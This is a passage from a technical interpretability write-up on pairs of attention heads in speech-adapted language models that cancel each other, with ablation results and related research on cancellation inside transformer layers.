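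### How they chose the pairs

In each model, Fedorchenko and Alumäe looked for the head that raised the loss most when blocked (the main head). They then searched its layer for the head whose output pointed most nearly in the opposite direction (the opposing head), measured by the average cosine between the two outputs. They accepted a pair only if both heads gave at least half their attention to the speech on average and the opposing head was far more opposed than any other head in the layer.

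This procedure selected one pair of heads per model, the same pair with all three projectors. In every pair, the heads share keys and values through grouped-query attention, although the selection rule did not require this. The layers have 24, 8 and 32 heads, in groups of three, two and four. If the opposing head were chosen at random from the other heads in the layer, it would share the main head's group in all three models about 1 time in 800. Shared values evidently make strong opposition easier. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that built-in subtraction works worse when the two heads read different values.

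The selection rule also favours cancelling pairs, because blocking only one head of such a pair makes that head seem more important than it is. So we can't infer how common these pairs are from finding one in each of three models.

### From two heads to one difference

Let $S$ be the set of speech positions and $v_i$ the value that both heads read at position $i$. At the current position $j$, the two heads together write

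$$\sum_{i \in S} \left(a^{(1)}_{ij}\, O^{(1)} + a^{(2)}_{ij}\, O^{(2)}\right) v_i$$

from the speech, where 1 is the main head and 2 the opposing head. This is not yet a subtraction of attention maps, because the two output matrices could do unrelated things to $v_i$. Fedorchenko and Alumäe assume that $O^{(2)} v_i \approx -\lambda\, O^{(1)} v_i$ with the same $\lambda$ for every speech embedding. Substituting this gives

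$$O^{(1)} \sum_{i \in S} \left(a^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{ij}\right) v_i$$

which is the output of a single head whose attention is the difference of the two maps. They choose the $\lambda$ that makes the assumption as accurate as possible in the least-squares sense:

$$\lambda = -\,\frac{\sum_i \big(O^{(1)} v_i\big)^\top \big(O^{(2)} v_i\big)}{\sum_i \big\|O^{(1)} v_i\big\|^2}$$

The table gives the results for all three models.

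| | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral 3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Main head, opposing head | H8, H6 | H1, H0 | H0, H2 |
| Median cosine of $O^{(1)}v_i$ and $O^{(2)}v_i$ | −0.72 to −0.74 | −0.66 to −0.67 | −0.78 to −0.79 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.78–0.82 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Share of attention on previous word, main head | 0.52–0.57 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.78–0.80 |
| The same share for the pair | 0.64–0.67 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.80–0.81 |
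| Word error rate, nothing blocked | 3.3–3.6% | 3.8–4.0% | 3.0–3.4% |
| Main head blocked | 45–56% | 58–149% | 5.1–13.8% |
| Both heads blocked | 3.8–7.2% | 15–39% | 3.3–4.2% |

The assumption is only roughly true, even though the cosines are strongly negative. The pairs subtract, but they also write a good deal that is unrelated to subtraction. If two vectors have a cosine of −0.73, a multiple of one can account for at most 53% of the squared length of the other. At the median cosines, the formula leaves out about 38% of the squared length of the opposing head's output in Ministral, 47% in Llama and 56% in Gemma.

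### Does the subtraction sharpen attention?

The attention shares in the table count only positive attention weights on speech. For the pair, Fedorchenko and Alumäe add up the positive part of $a^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{ij}$ and measure the share that falls on the speech of the previous word. In Llama, this share is about 0.1 higher for the pair than for the main head alone. The increase is smaller in Gemma and close to zero in Ministral.

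Ministral's result is what we would expect if its two heads attended almost identically. Subtracting 0.74 times a nearly identical attention map would shrink every weight to about a quarter of its original value and leave their proportions mostly unchanged. The pair would mostly weaken the main head's output rather than focus its attention.

Even the increase in Llama doesn't show that the opposing head has learned which positions are irrelevant. Subtracting an attention map that weights all positions equally would also raise the share, provided the main head attends more to each embedding of the previous word than to any other embedding. Fedorchenko and Alumäe don't compare the opposing head with such a map.

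### What happens when one or both heads lose the speech

The blocking results are better evidence of cancellation. In Llama, blocking the main head makes about half the words wrong. Blocking the opposing head as well brings the error rate most of the way back to normal. If the two heads made separate, useful contributions, blocking the second should not repair the damage. So most of the damage must come from the opposing head's output when the main head is not there to balance it.

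Suppose the main head gives an embedding of the previous word a weight of 0.6, the opposing head gives it 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The effective weight is then 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Blocking only the main head changes it to −0.4, so the model receives the same information with the wrong sign and at twice the strength. Blocking both heads makes it zero, which is much closer to the original 0.2.

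With only the opposing head blocked, the effective weight is 0.6, which is too large but has the right sign. This may be why blocking that head alone left the error rate unchanged in Gemma and Ministral (Fedorchenko and Alumäe give no figure for Llama). They take the blocking results as a sign that the two heads act as a unit. But if cancelling stray attention mattered for recognition, blocking the opposing head should have raised the error rate at least slightly, and it didn't in Gemma or Ministral.

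Llama also depends little on the pair. Blocking both heads raises its error rate by at most about four percentage points, even though the main head came first in the search for important heads. Fedorchenko and Alumäe acknowledge that the sharper attention shows how the pair processes speech, not how much recognition depends on the pair. In the regression model, by contrast, removing both heads does more damage than removing one, because the prediction consists entirely of the difference between the heads.

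In Gemma, blocking both heads also does much less damage than blocking the main head alone, so there is cancellation here too. But unlike in the other two models, the error rate stays at 15–39%, so the pair's combined output is important to Gemma. (The error rate can exceed 100% with the main head blocked because inserted words count as errors.) This may be partly because Gemma has far fewer heads, so each one matters more. Ten heads are about 5% of its total, compared with less than 2% in Llama and Ministral, and blocking ten induction heads also hurt Gemma most. We can't tell whether Gemma needs the sharpened attention or the part of the two outputs that isn't opposed, which is larger in Gemma than in the other models.

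These pairs have no matched control. Fedorchenko and Alumäe compared the induction heads with random heads but did not block other pairs that share keys and values.

### Limits of the speech result

The study provides no evidence that the heads' KQ circuits are mirrored like those in the models of He and colleagues. With shared keys, mirroring would require opposite query matrices, which Fedorchenko and Alumäe did not look for. Exact mirroring seems unlikely because the heads would then average different values, and their outputs could be strongly opposed only if those values were similar across most of the speech.

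The cosines also come only from speech embeddings. Each projector learned to produce inputs that suit these heads, so the heads may oppose each other less on ordinary tokens. Comparing the two output matrices on values from written text would show whether they do.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe say it is unclear how the heads arise in text pretraining. They point out that nobody trained these models to subtract attention, whereas Kong and colleagues had to adapt pretrained models to add something similar. The models are instruction-tuned, so the pairs could also have formed after pretraining.

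Ye and colleagues suggested that training may rarely make two output matrices exact opposites. The matrices in these three pairs are only approximately opposite, but they are close enough that blocking one head does more harm than blocking both.

### Cancellation between layers on ordinary text

Much of the cancellation that researchers have measured on text is between layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in several open-weight models and reports an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For independent random 4,096-dimensional vectors, even −0.1 would be about six standard deviations below zero.

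The size of this effect depends on the method. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) repeats the measurement while controlling for each layer's average contribution and for five dimensions with unusually large values, either of which can distort a cosine. It also finds that some pairs of late layers don't cancel. Averaging over the middle half of the layers, which includes such pairs, makes the cosine measured without these controls less negative in six of the ten models that showed cancellation.

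These figures describe whole layers, including their feed-forward parts. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) traces a similar effect to individual heads in a four-layer text model. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to the output of one head in layer 0, and only 0.12 of that output remains in the residual stream after layer 2. When the researchers prevented the six heads from reading the earlier head's output through their values, 0.91 remained. The cancellation therefore depends on the six heads reading what the earlier head wrote, as it does with suppression heads.

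### Opposition within a layer on ordinary text

In ordinary attention, two heads in the same layer can cancel each other because the output matrix can make their contributions sum to zero. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) notes this and therefore measures each head before applying that matrix. Including the matrix gave comparable results in three models, but the measure scores each head separately, so it would not detect a cancelling pair.

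Models also learn to subtract when the design makes it easy. *Multi-Token Attention* (2025) lets a model mix the attention weights of different heads using learned coefficients, and models often learn to subtract one head's weights from another's. The closest finding in an ordinary model comes from Jermyn and colleagues, who describe features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

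Those features come from a substitute layer, and cancellation in such a layer may be weak evidence about the original heads. In another experiment, the same team fitted features to the attention scores of several heads at once. The features unrelated to induction tended to cancel, with about half contributing positive scores and half negative. The cancellation did not improve the fit, and the team suspects a problem with the method.

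Small models trained on one task give clearer examples, but the arrangement can depend on what information the input includes. In Adhikari's name-completion model, one head computes a sum and the other computes a difference. When Adhikari trained the same design without position information, both heads attended mainly to the correct name, and accuracy fell from 100% to about 70%.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the closest known counterpart to mirrored KQ circuits in a large language model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and whether it is red. What they call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Banana and yellow together raise the concordance heads' attention scores and lower those of the discordance heads,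 while banana and red do the reverse. The eigenvalues of the KQ circuits also tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads.

The heads' outputs also push the answer in opposite directions. Concordance heads write features for a plausible property, which lead to "Yes", while discordance heads write features for a discordant statement, which lead to "No". When Kamath and colleagues replaced some of the "yellow" information with "red" on the query side, attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also respond to correct and incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23.

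This resembles the regression pair, in which one head responds to similarity and the other to dissimilarity. But concordance and discordance heads appear to be active in different cases rather than cancel a shared part, and writing two different features is not the same as writing one feature with opposite signs. Changing "No" to "Yes" also took stronger intervention than the reverse, which suggests the two sets are not exact opposites. Kamath and colleagues don't report whether heads from the two sets share a layer, or compare their OV circuits directly.
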